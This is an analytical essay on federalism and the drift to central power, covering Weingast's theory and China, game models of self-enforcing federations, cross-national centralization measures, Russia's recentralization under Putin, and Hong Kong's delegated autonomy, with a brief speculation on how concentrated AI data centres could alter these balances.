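The main statistical evidence for the theory comes from *Regional decentralization and fiscal incentives* (Jin, Qian and Weingast, 2005), which followed China's provinces over time. It found that the centre had mostly kept to its revenue contracts. The correlation between what a province raised and what it spent was about four times higher in the 1980s and 1990s than in the 1970s, so a province that collected more could spend more. Provinces whose contracts let them keep a larger share of extra revenue also saw faster growth in the non-state sector and more reform of state firms. This held after the study controlled for the usual measure of fiscal decentralization.

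The comparison is useful because it is within one country, so every province has the same national leadership and party. But the contracts were not randomly assigned. The centre gave Guangdong and Fujian special freedom to reform early, and it may have offered good terms to provinces that were likely to grow anyway. The comparison also measures the development of markets, not overall growth.

Studies disagree about how fiscal decentralization affects growth. Sun et al. describe a provincial study by Zhang and Zou, covering 1970 to 1992, which found that decentralization reduced growth. A later study that extended the data to 1999 also found a negative relationship, except from 1994 onward. Other researchers have reported the opposite from similar data.

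In *Did Government Decentralization Cause China's Economic Miracle?*, Cai and Treisman (2006) re-examined the claims that decentralization encouraged local experiments, restrained predatory interventions by the centre, gave officials a reason to promote development and hardened enterprises' budget constraints. They concluded that none of these claims convincingly linked decentralization to China's success. They attributed the good policies to a contest between pro-market and conservative factions in Beijing.

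Some of the evidence that Weingast and his co-authors use fits that account as well as their own. The deadlock after 1989 ended when Deng Xiaoping toured Guangdong in 1992 and used regional support to tip the balance in the central leadership. This could mean that the provinces protected reform, or that a powerful national leader protected it and used the provinces to do so. China had also handed powers to lower governments in 1958 and 1970, under a planned economy, so decentralization did not produce growth without markets. There is fairly good evidence that revenue rules changed what provincial officials did, but the larger claim that federalism explains the boom remains unproven.

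### From protecting markets to preventing capture

Even if Weingast is right about growth, the federalism he describes protects investors, which an autocrat may be happy to do. Montinola and colleagues state that market-preserving federalism "in no way depends" on individual rights, a constitution or democracy. In June 1989 the Chinese army crushed the protests in Beijing. Soon afterwards the provinces defeated an attempt to take away their economic powers, which were very valuable to factory managers but did nothing for the protesters.

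Two of the five capacities for refusal, own revenue and legal authority, overlap with Weingast's conditions. He does not require the other three, which are leaders who answer to local voters, local control of the police, and independent communications. A party could therefore capture the centre, appoint every governor and censor every newspaper without breaking any of his conditions, if it left the division of economic powers alone.

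Elections are one link between the two kinds of protection. Weingast describes a method of control that he and two co-authors call "tragic brilliance". The ruling party gives or withholds money for a town's water, roads and schools according to how the town votes, so people who dislike the party vote for it anyway. A town with enough tax revenue of its own can vote for the opposition and still repair its roads. Fiscal independence can thus help produce an independent mandate, but only where officials count the votes honestly and let the winner take office.

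Provinces also need a way to defend one another, a problem Weingast took up in later work on how federal rules sustain themselves. His 1995 theory mostly assumes a restrained centre, and he concedes that decentralization is unlikely to succeed in a truly predatory state. Provinces resisting capture have to deal with a predatory centre, which can deprive them of revenue, assign them duties they cannot afford or threaten their leaders.

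### If the most valuable capital is a few data centres

Applying Weingast's theory to AI requires inference. Suppose that a country's most valuable capital is a few large data centres and the models they run, and that their owners rely on the national government for chips, export licences and contracts.

Provinces would still compete for the buildings, since they can offer land, water and electricity. Once a data centre is built, its owner cannot easily move it, which lets the province raise taxes, as the high cost of moving did in the example. But a model's owner can copy it to another data centre with suitable chips, perhaps in hours. A province that tried to tax the model's earnings, if it had the power to do so, could lose them to a neighbour almost at once.

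Subnational autonomy looks like the condition most at risk. In Weingast's scheme, the centre has few opportunities to prey on firms because the provinces regulate most of the economy. If the most important firms negotiate directly with the centre, they lose that protection, and they can't regain it by moving to another province. They would have to leave the country, and the centre might refuse to let them take their chips or models.

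Institutionalized authority could weaken too. Li Peng's attempt failed partly because the centre could not keep track of so many scattered firms. A few data centres are much easier to watch, and so would be easier to take over. Hard budget constraints might also weaken if provinces lost revenue and came to rely on grants. The common market could survive intact, but it would restrain governments less.

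This argument assumes that AI capital stays concentrated. If open-weight models and cheaper hardware let thousands of firms do valuable work, those firms could still leave a province that mistreated them. Large AI companies might also restrain the centre by threatening to build abroad. But they would be bargaining to protect their own property, and the centre could satisfy them without giving anything to the provinces.

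## What keeps a federation from centralizing

De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997) argue in *Self-Enforcing Federalism* that a federation lasts only if its rules are self-enforcing, meaning that central and regional officials obey them because doing so serves their own interests.

It is hard to keep any federation from centralizing because a centre strong enough to defend the country can also overwhelm the states, while a weak one cannot make them pay for defence. Each state then leaves the bill to the others, which economists call free-riding. Reducing either danger tends to increase the other. Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781 to 1789, the US Congress could vote for an army but had to ask the states for the money, and many refused. Politicians proposed giving Congress the power to tax three times in the 1780s, but opponents defeated every proposal because they feared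 that once Congress could tax at all, nothing would limit how much it took.

### A game between the centre and the states

De Figueiredo and Weingast begin their model without a centre. Each year every state pays either 1 or nothing into a common fund. The fund buys something useful to all, such as a navy, and the states share the benefits equally whether or not they paid. If one state cheats by not paying, the others stop paying for good. Suppose that each unit paid in produces benefits worth 1.2, and that states value next year's benefits at 80 percent of this year's. Six states can just keep the fund going, because a state gains no more by cheating once than by continuing to cooperate, but with seven states it gains more by cheating.

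Larger groups may therefore need a centre to police them. In the version with a centre, each year has four steps:

1. Each state pays 1 to the centre, pays nothing, or leaves the federation.
2. Each state that stayed but paid nothing runs a fixed risk of exposure.
3. The centre fines the states it has caught, spends part of its income on public goods for the states, and keeps the rest.
4. Everyone sees what the centre did, and the next year begins.

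The fine has to be large enough to deter cheating. If the centre catches half the cheats, for instance, a fine of 2 or more is enough.

The harder problem is stopping the centre from keeping the states' money. Suppose each dollar the centre spends on a state is worth $1.50 to that state, and the centre values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. A state gains from membership only if the centre spends more than 67 cents of each dollar the state pays on that state. If the centre kept the whole dollar, the states would leave and it would get nothing afterwards. Keeping 10 cents every year is worth as much to the centre as taking one dollar now, since 0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 1. The centre will therefore honour the bargain if the states let it keep at least 10 cents of each dollar.

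Any arrangement in which the centre spends between 67 and 90 cents can last. At 67 cents the centre takes all the gains from union. At 90 cents each state gains 35 cents a year. A weakness of the model is that it allows so many outcomes that it cannot predict which one a country will end up with.

A constitution can help the states get the better end of this range. In the model, they vote before the game begins on the least they will accept, and they choose 90 cents. If the centre ever spends less, they all withdraw. The threat is credible because each state knows what the others will treat as a breach. The published version of *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo 2005) describes constitutions as coordinating devices in this sense. On this view, the text restrains the centre even without a court to enforce it, as long as the states read it the same way.

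States often disagree about what counts as a breach of the federal bargain. In the nullification crisis of 1828–33, South Carolina claimed that any state could set aside a federal law it thought unconstitutional, and it set aside a federal tariff. If every state had its own idea of a breach, the national government could not have made any of them contribute. President Andrew Jackson defeated the doctrine, but he also helped build a broad agreement that the national government should do little to regulate the economy. De Figueiredo and Weingast argue that this agreement restrained the national government for a generation, because politicians who broke it would have lost elections. The agreement also kept the national government from interfering with slavery, as many southern politicians wanted.

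States usually can't leave a federation freely, so the model adds a cost of exit, such as the risk of war. If that cost is 2, the range the centre spends out of each dollar in the example falls from 67–90 cents to 53–72 cents. At 53 cents, a state gets back only 80 cents' worth of benefits for each dollar, but it stays because it would lose just as much by leaving. Even if the states were perfectly united, they could make the centre spend at most 72 cents. The army that makes a centre useful for defence also makes leaving dangerous, so the states have to decide how much protection is worth the loss of bargaining power. When the centre designs the federation, it gives itself more power than the states would have given it.

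A lasting bargain also depends on the centre's patience. If the centre values next year's income at only 60 percent of this year's, it will spend at most 60 cents, even when exit is free. The states need 67 cents, so no bargain can last. By the same reasoning, a leader who expects to lose the next election has less to gain from respecting the states. The prospect of capture makes the problem worse. In the model, the centre always faces the same punishment next year, but a leader who captures the centre may be able to prevent that punishment.

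De Figueiredo and Weingast see the Chinese governors' refusal in 1989 as this kind of joint punishment. Mao had recentralized twice, before the reforms gave the provinces so much to lose. With Michael McFaul, they later applied the model to Russia in *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* (2007). These cases make the model plausible, but its designers chose them as illustrations and do not claim that they prove it.

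### When it pays to refuse

In the model, all the states punish a breach together, but a real governor has to decide without knowing what the others will do. The following figures are hypothetical and do not come from de Figueiredo and Weingast.

Suppose a state loses 4 units if it complies with a central demand. If it refuses, it loses 1 if enough other states also refuse, because the central government then backs down, and 6 if they do not. If p is the chance that enough others refuse, the expected loss from refusing is 1 × p + 6 × (1 − p), or 6 − 5p. This is less than 4 only when p is above 0.4, so a governor who puts p at 0.5 will refuse.

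Now suppose the centre raises the loss for a failed refusal from 6 to 10. The expected loss from refusing becomes 10 − 9p, so refusing is better than complying only if p is above two thirds. If every governor still puts p at 50 percent, they will all comply, even though they dislike the demand as much as before and the centre has not had to punish anyone. AI might let the centre make such a threat with fewer resources, though no one has yet observed this in a federation.

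The centre can also use money. If a grant halves the loss from complying, from 4 to 2, the threshold rises to 0.8 even with the original punishment. A governor from the president's party may lose very little by complying. If he loses less than 1, he will comply even when he is certain the others will refuse.

The centre also does not have to make its demand of every state at once. If it singles out one, the others can avoid trouble by doing nothing, so they are less likely to help. Madison expected encroachments to alarm all the states because he imagined the centre threatening all of them. A clear constitutional rule can help, because when the centre breaks it, the other states can see that they may be next. But the rule helps much less if the breach is small or lawyers can argue about whether it is a breach.

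### Explanations for the drift to the centre

Many scholars have expected federations to centralize over time. In *Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*, Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2019) tested those scholars' explanations on Australia, Canada, Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States. They scored how far each state or province controlled its own affairs every ten years from the federation's founding to 2010.

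The political scientist Jenna Bednar explains that the centre can gain power a little at a time because states are unlikely to start a fight over a small encroachment, especially if it might be an honest mistake. Yet if the states punished every small breach severely, they could destroy the federation themselves. In *The Robust Federation* (2008) she argues that a federation therefore needs several overlapping safeguards. Courts can correct minor breaches with little disruption, and voters can punish major ones. Parties and the structure of the central government provide further checks, and one safeguard may work where another fails. According to Dardanelli and colleagues' companion article, *Conceptualizing, Measuring, and Theorizing Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations* (2019), she thought the best protection was a "federal culture", in which citizens themselves value the division of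 powers.

The six federations did mostly change in small steps. More than three-quarters of the changes in lawmaking power moved a score by a single point on a seven-point scale. This fits Bednar's account, but it doesn't prove encroachment, because the same pattern would appear if voters willingly gave the centre new tasks every few years. Courts clearly affected the balance of power in Australia, Canada and the United States, where it shifted as judges changed their views. But Dardanelli and colleagues note that judges rarely stray far from public opinion and the views of elected politicians, so courts may be a weak safeguard when the centre is popular.

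William Riker thought that parties mattered most, because governors will do what national leaders want if those leaders control their party, whatever powers the constitution gives them. He suggested that "one can measure federalism by measuring parties". Britain is an example. *A Political Theory of Decentralization Dynamics* (Amat, Jurado and León, 2009) describes an argument by Bednar and two co-authors that Britain worked much like a federation after 1688, because power in London was divided and members of Parliament put their own localities first. This lasted until disciplined national parties developed in the nineteenth century.

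Centralization may also shape parties, since politicians have more reason to build national parties once the centre makes the important decisions. Amat and colleagues think that parties and centralization affect each other. A prime minister who lacks a majority may give a region more powers in return for its party's votes. The regional party then has more to offer its voters and can ask for more next time.

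Riker's explanation did only moderately well in the six-federation study. It fits Australia and Canada, but Switzerland and the United States centralized a great deal even though their parties were comparatively decentralized. In India, national parties lost much of their influence to regional ones, but the states gained less power than the theory predicts.

In 1927, the German finance official Johannes Popitz proposed what is now called Popitz's law, which holds that the central government's share of public spending grows over time. Technology is one possible reason, because it lets people and firms operate across provincial borders, and they then want the same rules and services everywhere.

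Spending data from the late twentieth century do not support the law. Arzaghi and Henderson (2002) found in *Why Countries Are Fiscally Decentralizing* that, in countries with more than 10 million people, the central government's average share of government consumption fell from 74 percent in 1975 to 64 percent in 1995. But their sample grew from 39 countries to 48 over that period, which may explain part of the fall. Their measure also leaves out pensions and other transfer payments, which central governments tend to provide. Studies of federations over longer periods have often found that the centre's fiscal share rose.

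Centralization in the six federations sped up during some wars and slumps. Another common explanation for centralization is therefore that the centre takes emergency powers in a crisis and may not give them back. But many steps came in ordinary times, similar shocks had different effects in different countries, and the old division of powers sometimes largely returned after a war.

Grants gave the centre influence over fields that it had no direct power to control. In Australia and the United States, the national government first increased its own revenue and then offered the states money with conditions. A state can refuse a grant, but its residents still pay the national taxes that fund it. Weingast argues that some central governments prefer a centralized federation because it leaves them free to choose who benefits. Grants were much less important in the other four countries. Switzerland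 centralized mainly by amending its constitution, often with voters' approval.

### What the measures show

The best-known measure of regional power, the Regional Authority Index, seems to contradict the claim that power drifts to the center, because it shows regional authority rising in many countries. Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2016) present the index in *Measuring Regional Authority*. It scores regional governments for every year since 1950, and the current version covers 96 countries up to 2018, according to the project's page, *Regional Authority*. Five of its ten dimensions concern self-rule, or what a region can do at home. These are its institutions, the range of its policies, its taxes, its borrowing, and whether it has its own assembly and executive. The other five concern shared rule, which is a region's say in national laws, policy, taxes, borrowing and constitutional change.

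Its scores rest mainly on constitutions and statutes, supplemented by other research and expert advice. They therefore record a new regional parliament well, but can miss a grant condition or court ruling that narrows an existing parliament's powers. The self-rule scores for Canada, Switzerland and the United States did not change between 1950 and 2010, although other research shows that power shifted considerably in all three.

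Dardanelli and colleagues designed their study to detect such shifts. For each of 22 policy fields, they scored who makes the laws and who carries them out, from 1 (only the centre) to 7 (only the states or provinces). They also gave five scores for the finances of the states or provinces, covering own revenue, limits on taxation, conditional grants, how strict the grant conditions are and freedom to borrow. The scores depend on the researchers' judgment, though outside experts checked them.

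| Measure | Kind of power | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional Authority Index | Formal self-rule and shared rule | 96 countries, 1950–2018 | Regional authority rose in many countries |
| Dardanelli and colleagues | Control of lawmaking, administration and money | Six federations, founding to 2010 | Five centralized and Canada decentralized slightly |
| Arzaghi and Henderson | Central share of government consumption | 39 to 48 countries, 1975–95 | The average fell from 74 to 64 percent |

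These results are compatible because a unitary state that creates elected regions raises the index, while an old federation can centralize without changing its formal institutions. In Australia and Switzerland, every recorded change in lawmaking power favoured the centre, as did 89 percent of those in the United States. Germany and India began with stronger centres and changed less, and both decentralized very slightly after 1980.

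The states' ability to refuse depends partly on which kind of power they lost. In Switzerland and the United States, lawmaking moved to the centre much more than administration did, so cantons and states increasingly carried out national policies. They had less legal authority, but the centre still needed their officials. Schools and law enforcement remained among the most decentralized fields in all six countries. Swiss and American governments below the national level also raised most of their own revenue, although the grants they received came with strict conditions.

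Dardanelli and colleagues chose federations that had been stable and continuously democratic, so their sample leaves out those where someone captured the central government. Their data on Germany start in 1949, well after Papen and Hitler had ended the states' autonomy. The drift toward centralization in their data happened under governments that voters could still remove, and voters may have wanted much of it.

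Constitutional design made little difference to how far the six federations centralized. Australia, Switzerland and the United States all reserve powers not given to the centre for their states or cantons, and all three centralized heavily. Australia and Switzerland also require a referendum to amend the constitution, which blocked some proposals but did not stop the overall trend towards centralization.

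Canada began as the most centralized of the four federations founded before the First World War and is now the least centralized of all six, even though its constitution does not reserve unlisted powers to the provinces. Canada has a few large provinces with powerful governments, relatively separate economies and many residents who feel strong loyalty to their province. Quebec, the second-largest province, regards itself as a nation, so the federal government risks a movement for independence if it takes too much power from Quebec.

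## Russia: how the regions lost their autonomy after 2000

In the early 1990s the republic of Tatarstan, an oil producer on the Volga, had leverage over Moscow much like Quebec's over Ottawa. Its leaders were close to seceding, and they stayed out of the 1993 referendum on Russia's new constitution. President Boris Yeltsin settled the dispute in 1994 with a bilateral treaty that gave Tatarstan powers beyond those in the constitution. Other regions then wanted their own treaties. Yeltsin's government had signed 38 by mid-1998 (Starodubtsev, *Federalism and Regional Policy in Contemporary Russia*, 2018), but none was in force twenty years later.

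### What the regions held in the 1990s

Russia then had 89 regions, 21 of them republics named after non-Russian peoples. By the end of the decade, regional leaders had most of the five capacities. Voters chose nearly all the governors. Regional budgets received 56 percent of the country's budget revenue in 1998, up from 39.7 percent in 1992, and Tatarstan, Bashkortostan and Sakha refused to pass on taxes they had collected for the federal budget.

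Police and prosecutors worked for the federal government, but governors effectively controlled them. The Jamestown Foundation noted at the time that this gave governors a decisive voice in local disputes over money and property. *Putin's Federal Reform Package* (Orttung 2001) points out that most governors also controlled the main regional media, especially television. Governors sat in the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, where they could vote against federal laws that threatened them.

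Their legal authority was much weaker. The 1993 constitution gives every region the same powers, so the treaties violated it. It also lists many powers that the centre and the regions share, without settling who does what. Vladimir Lysenko, a federal official who had opposed such a list in 1992, later called it a "bomb". The treaties resolved most of these shared matters in the regions' favour, but a treaty was only a bargain with one president, and his successor had constitutional grounds for taking the powers back.

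### The Kremlin's case

Vladimir Putin became president in May 2000. His priorities included a stronger chain of command from the Kremlin down and a single legal and economic space, according to Hahn's *Putin's Federal Reforms*. Federal officials complained that thousands of regional laws contradicted the constitution or federal statutes. They also had reason to complain about democracy in the regions. Tatarstan's president, Mintimer Shaimiev, won re-election in 1996 as the only candidate, so Riker's objection to American federalism applies there too.

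Local governments often damaged the economy. *Federalism with and without Political Centralization* (Blanchard and Shleifer, 2000) describes two ways they kept new firms from growing. Some governments protected old factories from competition, and others could not stop their own officials from demanding bribes.

The complaints were fair, but they do not explain why the Kremlin ended elections for governor. Courts could strike down an unlawful regional law while voters continued to choose the governor. The federal government had earlier gone to the Constitutional Court to stop some regions from letting their legislatures choose the governor. In 2004 it introduced a similar system nationwide, in which regional legislatures voted on a candidate picked by the president. Putin then reappointed Shaimiev, who stayed in office until 2010.

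### Recentralization, 1998–2026

| Year | Change | Capacity it weakened most |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Federal districts under presidential envoys | Own officials and police |
| 2000 | Governors lose their seats in the upper house | Legal authority, because they could no longer vote on federal laws |
| 2000 | President gains a power to dismiss governors | Independent mandate |
| From 2000 | New budget and tax rules | Own revenue |
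| 2004 | End of direct elections for governors | Independent mandate |
| 2012 | Elections return with a filter on candidates | Independent mandate, only partly restored |
| 2017 | Tatarstan's treaty lapses | Legal authority |
| 2021 | Law on public power | Legal authority and independent mandate |
| 2025 | Law on local government | The independent mandate of towns and districts |

Power began shifting from the regions to Moscow before Putin's presidency. In August 1998 a financial crisis emptied the federal treasury, and the new prime minister, Yevgeny Primakov, used the emergency to get a tighter budget through parliament. Powerful governors backed their own party, Fatherland–All Russia, in the December 1999 parliamentary election. It lost to Unity, a new party that supported Putin, and the governors were divided when he took office.

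On 13 May 2000, six days after his inauguration, Putin grouped the regions into seven federal districts, each with a presidential envoy. Prosecutors, police, tax inspectors and the security service reorganized around the districts. Vladimir Gel'man explains in a memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, that the aim was to make these agencies less dependent on governors.

An August 2000 law replaced the governors in the Federation Council with full-time representatives. The governors lost their immunity from prosecution along with their seats. In 2003 the chamber passed a sweeping redistribution of powers with only nine votes against, which Starodubtsev attributes to the absence of the real regional leaders.

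Another law let the president dismiss governors for certain violations of federal law. The German research institute SWP estimated that the procedure would take 7 to 23 months and knew of no case of its use. Governors received a similar power over most mayors, which partly compensated them. Solnik, writing in 2000, argued that the details of the reforms did not support the talk of recentralization. This was a reasonable reading at the time, when no governor had yet lost his post under the new rules.

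The regions' share of budget revenue fell from an average of 50.9 percent in 1992–99 to 37.9 percent in 2003–11, as more of it went to Moscow. Federal grants grew as the regions' own revenue fell, so the regions could still pay for schools and clinics, but more of their money now depended on decisions in Moscow.

In 2003 a commission under Dmitry Kozak, one of Putin's aides, used ordinary law to divide public duties among the levels of government. Two senators objected that this amounted to changing the constitution without amending it. Kozak replied, "The Constitution is how the legislator interprets it and how the court interprets it." Starodubtsev, who is more sympathetic to Kozak, argues that the constitution had always described a centralized federation and that the treaties of the 1990s had departed from it.

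In September 2004 terrorists took about 1,200 people hostage at a school in Beslan, in the North Caucasus, and some 330 died. Putin responded by proposing to end direct elections for governors, arguing that the federal and regional executives had to work as a single body. The upper house approved the change that December, as the Forum of Federations records. The president would now nominate each governor, and the regional legislature would confirm the nominee. The president could also dismiss a governor who had lost his confidence, without the slow procedure of 2000. In 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev used this power to remove Yury Luzhkov, mayor of Moscow for 18 years, by decree.

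Medvedev restored direct elections for governor in 2012, after large protests over a parliamentary election. But candidates now needed signatures from 5 to 10 percent of the region's municipal deputies and elected mayors, spread across at least three-quarters of its districts. The ruling party, United Russia, controlled most local councils, so a serious opponent usually needed its permission to run. A 2013 law let regions drop direct elections again. Dagestan is one that did, and its parliament still chooses the head of the republic from the president's nominees.

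The elections that remain give a governor little protection. Alexander Bogomaz of Bryansk, on the Ukrainian border, won his third election in 2025 with 78.78 percent of the vote, according to Pravda.ru's *Governors of Two Russian Regions Bordering Ukraine Step Down in One Day* (2026). He left office eight months later, and the Kremlin described his departure as voluntary. Putin named Yegor Kovalchuk, a former official in occupied Luhansk, as acting governor, and Kovalchuk won the election that September.

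Tatarstan held out longest. It renewed its treaty in 2007 in a weaker form, for ten years, and in 2017 the Kremlin let it expire. It was the last one any region had. The federal law of December 2021 placed regional governments in a "unified system of public power", removed the limit on governors' consecutive terms and barred them from using the title of president. It passed even though Tatarstan's parliament had voted against the bill. Tatarstan had ignored a similar ban on the title passed in 2010, but this time it complied, and since early 2023 its leader has been called the "Rais", a word of Arabic origin for a chief.

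The local government law of March 2025 extended the chain of command to towns and districts by giving heads of municipalities a regional state post as well as their local one. Vechernyaya Kazan's *Татарстан лишает мэров депутатских кресел ради новой вертикали* (2026) reports that Tatarstan's parliament adapted its own law in September 2026, allowing the republic's leader to start proceedings to remove district heads for serious violations. The leader depends on the president, so a district head who defies Moscow can expect pressure from his own region.

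Regions could still refuse part of this reform. The Kremlin seemed to favour abolishing the lowest tier of local government, the village and small-town councils. By November 2025, 33 regions had abolished it completely and 25 had not converted any districts, according to Vedomosti's *Почему Чечня решилась на реформу МСУ перед выборами главы республики* (2026). In the Altai Republic the authorities went ahead despite mass protests. In Khakassia the Communist governor vetoed the change, and the United Russia-majority legislature dropped its attempt to override him. Tatarstan also kept both tiers, and in November 2026 a columnist for its news agency was still defending the decision in *От земств до наших дней* (2026).

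These are real refusals, but they concern how a region organizes its villages. Appointments in late 2026 moved away from regional autonomy. Vedomosti's *Кого привели в свои команды новые губернаторы* (2026) describes new governors filling senior posts with people from outside the region. Kovalchuk brought in four outsiders as deputies in October alone. In Belgorod the new governor, a general, compared himself to a commander and his head of government to a chief of staff.

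### Why the regions gave way

The governors of 1999 had elections, money, television stations and a vote on federal laws, yet most gave these up with little resistance. De Figueiredo and colleagues argue that Russia never had a self-enforcing bargain. They compare the republics that withheld taxes to the American states that refused to fund Congress under the Articles of Confederation. The opposite problem arose once the centre grew too strong, because it could then take more from the regions, and they gained less from belonging to the federation.

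Their model also helps explain why the regions did not defend one another. With 38 separate treaties, they had no common standard for what counted as a breach, and when Moscow withdrew one republic's privileges, the others lost nothing. The regions also could not credibly threaten to leave after federal troops invaded Chechnya in 1994 and again in 1999.

But this cannot be the whole explanation. The reform of the upper house and the end of elections for governor each affected every governor at once, so by Madison's reasoning both should have alarmed them all. One difference is that a governor could personally benefit from appointment. Many were approaching their term limits, and a president who trusted them could keep them in office without the risk of an election. Voters lost the most in 2004, and they took no part in the negotiations.

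Blanchard and Shleifer start from a different problem, which is why Chinese local governments helped new firms while Russian ones obstructed them. In their model, a local government can either encourage growth or block it. Growth brings in extra revenue *y*, of which the local government keeps a share *a*. Blocking growth brings a private benefit *b*, such as favours from an old factory. The centre can also change a local leader's chance of keeping his job. Let *p* be his chance of staying in power if he encourages growth, divided by his chance if he blocks it. He will choose growth if

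*p* × *a* × *y* > *b*.

Suppose growth would produce 100 in new revenue and blocking it is worth 60 to a regional leader. If the centre can dismiss leaders who block growth, so that *p* is 4, the leader will favour growth if he keeps just over 15 percent of the new revenue. If local bosses decide elections and *p* is 0.5, he would need more than 120 percent, which no ordinary division of the revenue can provide.

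Blanchard and Shleifer put China in the first position, because the Communist Party appointed and dismissed governors and promoted successful ones to Beijing. They thought *p* in Russia was probably below 1. Russian governors ran without national parties, and the Kremlin could do little to help or hurt them. It had some influence through national television and the gas and electricity monopolies, which supplied cheap energy to cooperative regions. The share *a* was also lower in Russia, as in the estimates Weingast collected.

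They concluded that Russia needed more political centralization. They hoped it would come through competitive national parties, but warned that it might instead involve suspending democracy. Russia centralized in the second way, and what followed exposes the model's assumption that the centre wants growth more than local leaders do. A centre that can dismiss governors can reward them for whatever it likes. Starodubtsev describes regional elites competing to show their loyalty, above all by delivering votes. The economy grew fast until 2008, but the oil price rose at the same time, so the boom is weak evidence for the theory.

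Oil offers a separate explanation. The average price rose from under $15 a barrel in 1998 to more than $90 in 2008, and the federal government took most of the tax on extraction. This let it pay its police and prosecutors properly and reward cooperative governors with grants. Oil explains the later steps better than the first ones, since Primakov tightened the budget when the government was short of money, and Putin reformed the upper house before most of the boom. Oil also did not have to strengthen the centre. In the 1990s it had strengthened Tatarstan, and it stopped doing so largely because Moscow rewrote the tax rules.

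The lack of independent parties explains more of what happened. Most governors had won office as individuals, so no party united them when the Kremlin put pressure on them. Their one serious attempt at a joint party lost the 1999 election and merged with the winner two years later. A 2001 law then required every party to have branches in at least half of the regions, which ruled out regional parties like those that gained influence in India. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Kremlin took control of the regional election commissions and later invited governors into leading roles in United Russia. Governors' careers then depended on the party they would have had to oppose to defend their regions' autonomy.

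The Kremlin caused some of this weakness, so parties don't fully explain the first defeats. But the explanations are compatible. The governors had no common rule to defend and no organization to defend one with, and oil money later made it cheap to keep them loyal.

### Digital tools came afterwards

Little of this depended on digital technology. Moscow first used online voting in a city election in 2019, two years after the last treaty lapsed. In the 2021 parliamentary election, opposition candidates led in several Moscow districts until officials added the online votes, and then all of them lost. Opponents alleged fraud, which the authorities denied. Online voting matters for a local mandate because polling station staff do not count the votes and observers there cannot check them. But the Kremlin already controlled the commissions that counted paper ballots. Online voting has also not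 reached every region. Mordovia did not use it in September 2026, according to Pravda.ru's *В Республике Мордовия пройдет 168 избирательных кампаний в сентябре 2026 года* (2026), though its voters could use electronic terminals at polling stations in Moscow.

Facial recognition has made it easier to find individual protesters. In 2019 Moscow police arrested Nikolai Glukhin in the metro after he had travelled on it with a cardboard figure of a jailed activist. The European Court of Human Rights concluded in 2023 that the police had used facial recognition to find him and that this violated his rights. The technology may discourage the street protests that a defiant region would need, but the president can remove a governor without it.

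Digital communications helped one governor for a time. Vyacheslav Gladkov of Belgorod posted about Ukrainian drone attacks on the messaging app Telegram, where he had more than 460,000 subscribers, equal to over 30 percent of his region's population. In February 2026 he warned that slowing the app down could delay urgent alerts. In The Moscow Times' *Governor Reshuffle in Border Regions Shows How Kremlin Is Militarizing Russia’s Elites* (2026), an unnamed source close to the Kremlin said that the authorities had forbidden him to release such information and that he carried on because he thought it saved lives. Putin replaced him in May. Other accounts mention exhaustion and corruption scandals, so the channel may not have been the reason. Gladkov was popular and could reach residents directly, but he still depended on the Kremlin to keep his post.

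## Hong Kong: autonomy granted by the centre that can redefine it

Hong Kong had more means to resist central control than any Russian region. It issues its own currency, sets its own taxes, sends no revenue to Beijing, and runs its own police and common-law courts. It has kept all of these powers, but since 2020 Beijing has written a new criminal law for the city and redesigned its elections, and no Hong Kong institution could stop it.

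### The Joint Declaration and the Basic Law

Britain ruled Hong Kong until 1997. In the Joint Declaration, a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised that the city would keep a high degree of autonomy and its existing way of life for fifty years after the handover. The treaty did not provide for a court or arbitrator to decide whether China had kept these promises. In 1990, China's legislature, the National People's Congress, put them into a national statute, the Basic Law.

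Hong Kong's autonomy is therefore delegated. Article 2 states that the Congress "authorizes" the city to exercise it. The official English text, which a US congressional commission reproduces in CECC's *Basic Law of the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region*, pairs most of the grants with a power for Beijing:

| Field | What Hong Kong received | What Beijing kept |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Its own taxes, currency and reserves | No power to tax the city or take its revenue |
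| Police | Responsibility for public order | Appointment of the police commissioner, whom the city's leader nominates |
| Courts | The final decision in each case | The final say on what the Basic Law means |
| Lawmaking | Its own legislature | Power to invalidate some local laws and add some national ones |
| Government | A leader, the chief executive, selected locally | Appointment of the chief executive and other senior officials |

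Under Article 18 of the Basic Law, national laws apply in Hong Kong only if they are listed in Annex III. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the Congress between annual sessions, can add laws to the list. It must consult the city's government but does not need that government's consent. The added laws must concern defence, foreign affairs or other matters outside the city's autonomy.

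Article 23 requires Hong Kong to pass laws "on its own" against treason, secession, sedition and subversion. The government tried to do so in 2003, but about half a million people marched against the bill. A pro-business party then withdrew its support, and the government dropped the bill.

Article 158, as set out in HKU Libraries' *Textual History*, gives the Standing Committee the power to interpret the Basic Law. Hong Kong's courts may also interpret it when deciding cases. But if a case depends on provisions about Beijing's responsibilities or its relationship with the city, the courts must ask the Standing Committee for an interpretation before giving a final judgment, and they must follow it.

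The Standing Committee first used its power to interpret the Basic Law in 1999, after Hong Kong's top court gave many children born on the mainland the right to live in the city. The Hong Kong government feared that more than 1.6 million people would come, so it asked Beijing for a narrower reading and got one. In 2004 the Standing Committee interpreted the annexes on elections (text in China Daily, *Basic Law of the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region*, 2016). The annexes let the city change its voting system after 2007 if the chief executive and two-thirds of legislators agreed. The Standing Committee decided that it first had to rule on whether any change was needed, a step the annexes had not mentioned.

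Courts in a federation can also read state or provincial powers narrowly, as American and Australian judges have done, but those judges are at least formally independent of both sides. In Hong Kong, the central government has the power to settle disputes over autonomy to which it is a party.

### The National Security Law

In 2019 the Hong Kong government proposed a bill that would have let it send criminal suspects to the mainland for trial. Huge marches followed, and then months of violence. Protesters broke into the legislature and threw petrol bombs, and police fired tear gas and sometimes live rounds. The government withdrew the bill. That November, pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of the 18 district councils.

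Hong Kong residents forced the withdrawal of two major bills, in 2003 and 2019. The city's own government had sponsored both, so the resistance came from the public rather than the subnational government. A chief executive who depends on Beijing for appointment has little reason to lead such resistance.

Beijing then stopped relying on the local legislature. In May 2020 the Congress told its Standing Committee to write a security law for Hong Kong. The committee passed the law on 30 June and added it to Annex III, and the chief executive brought it into force that night. Hong Kong's legislators never voted on it, and residents first saw the full text when it took effect.

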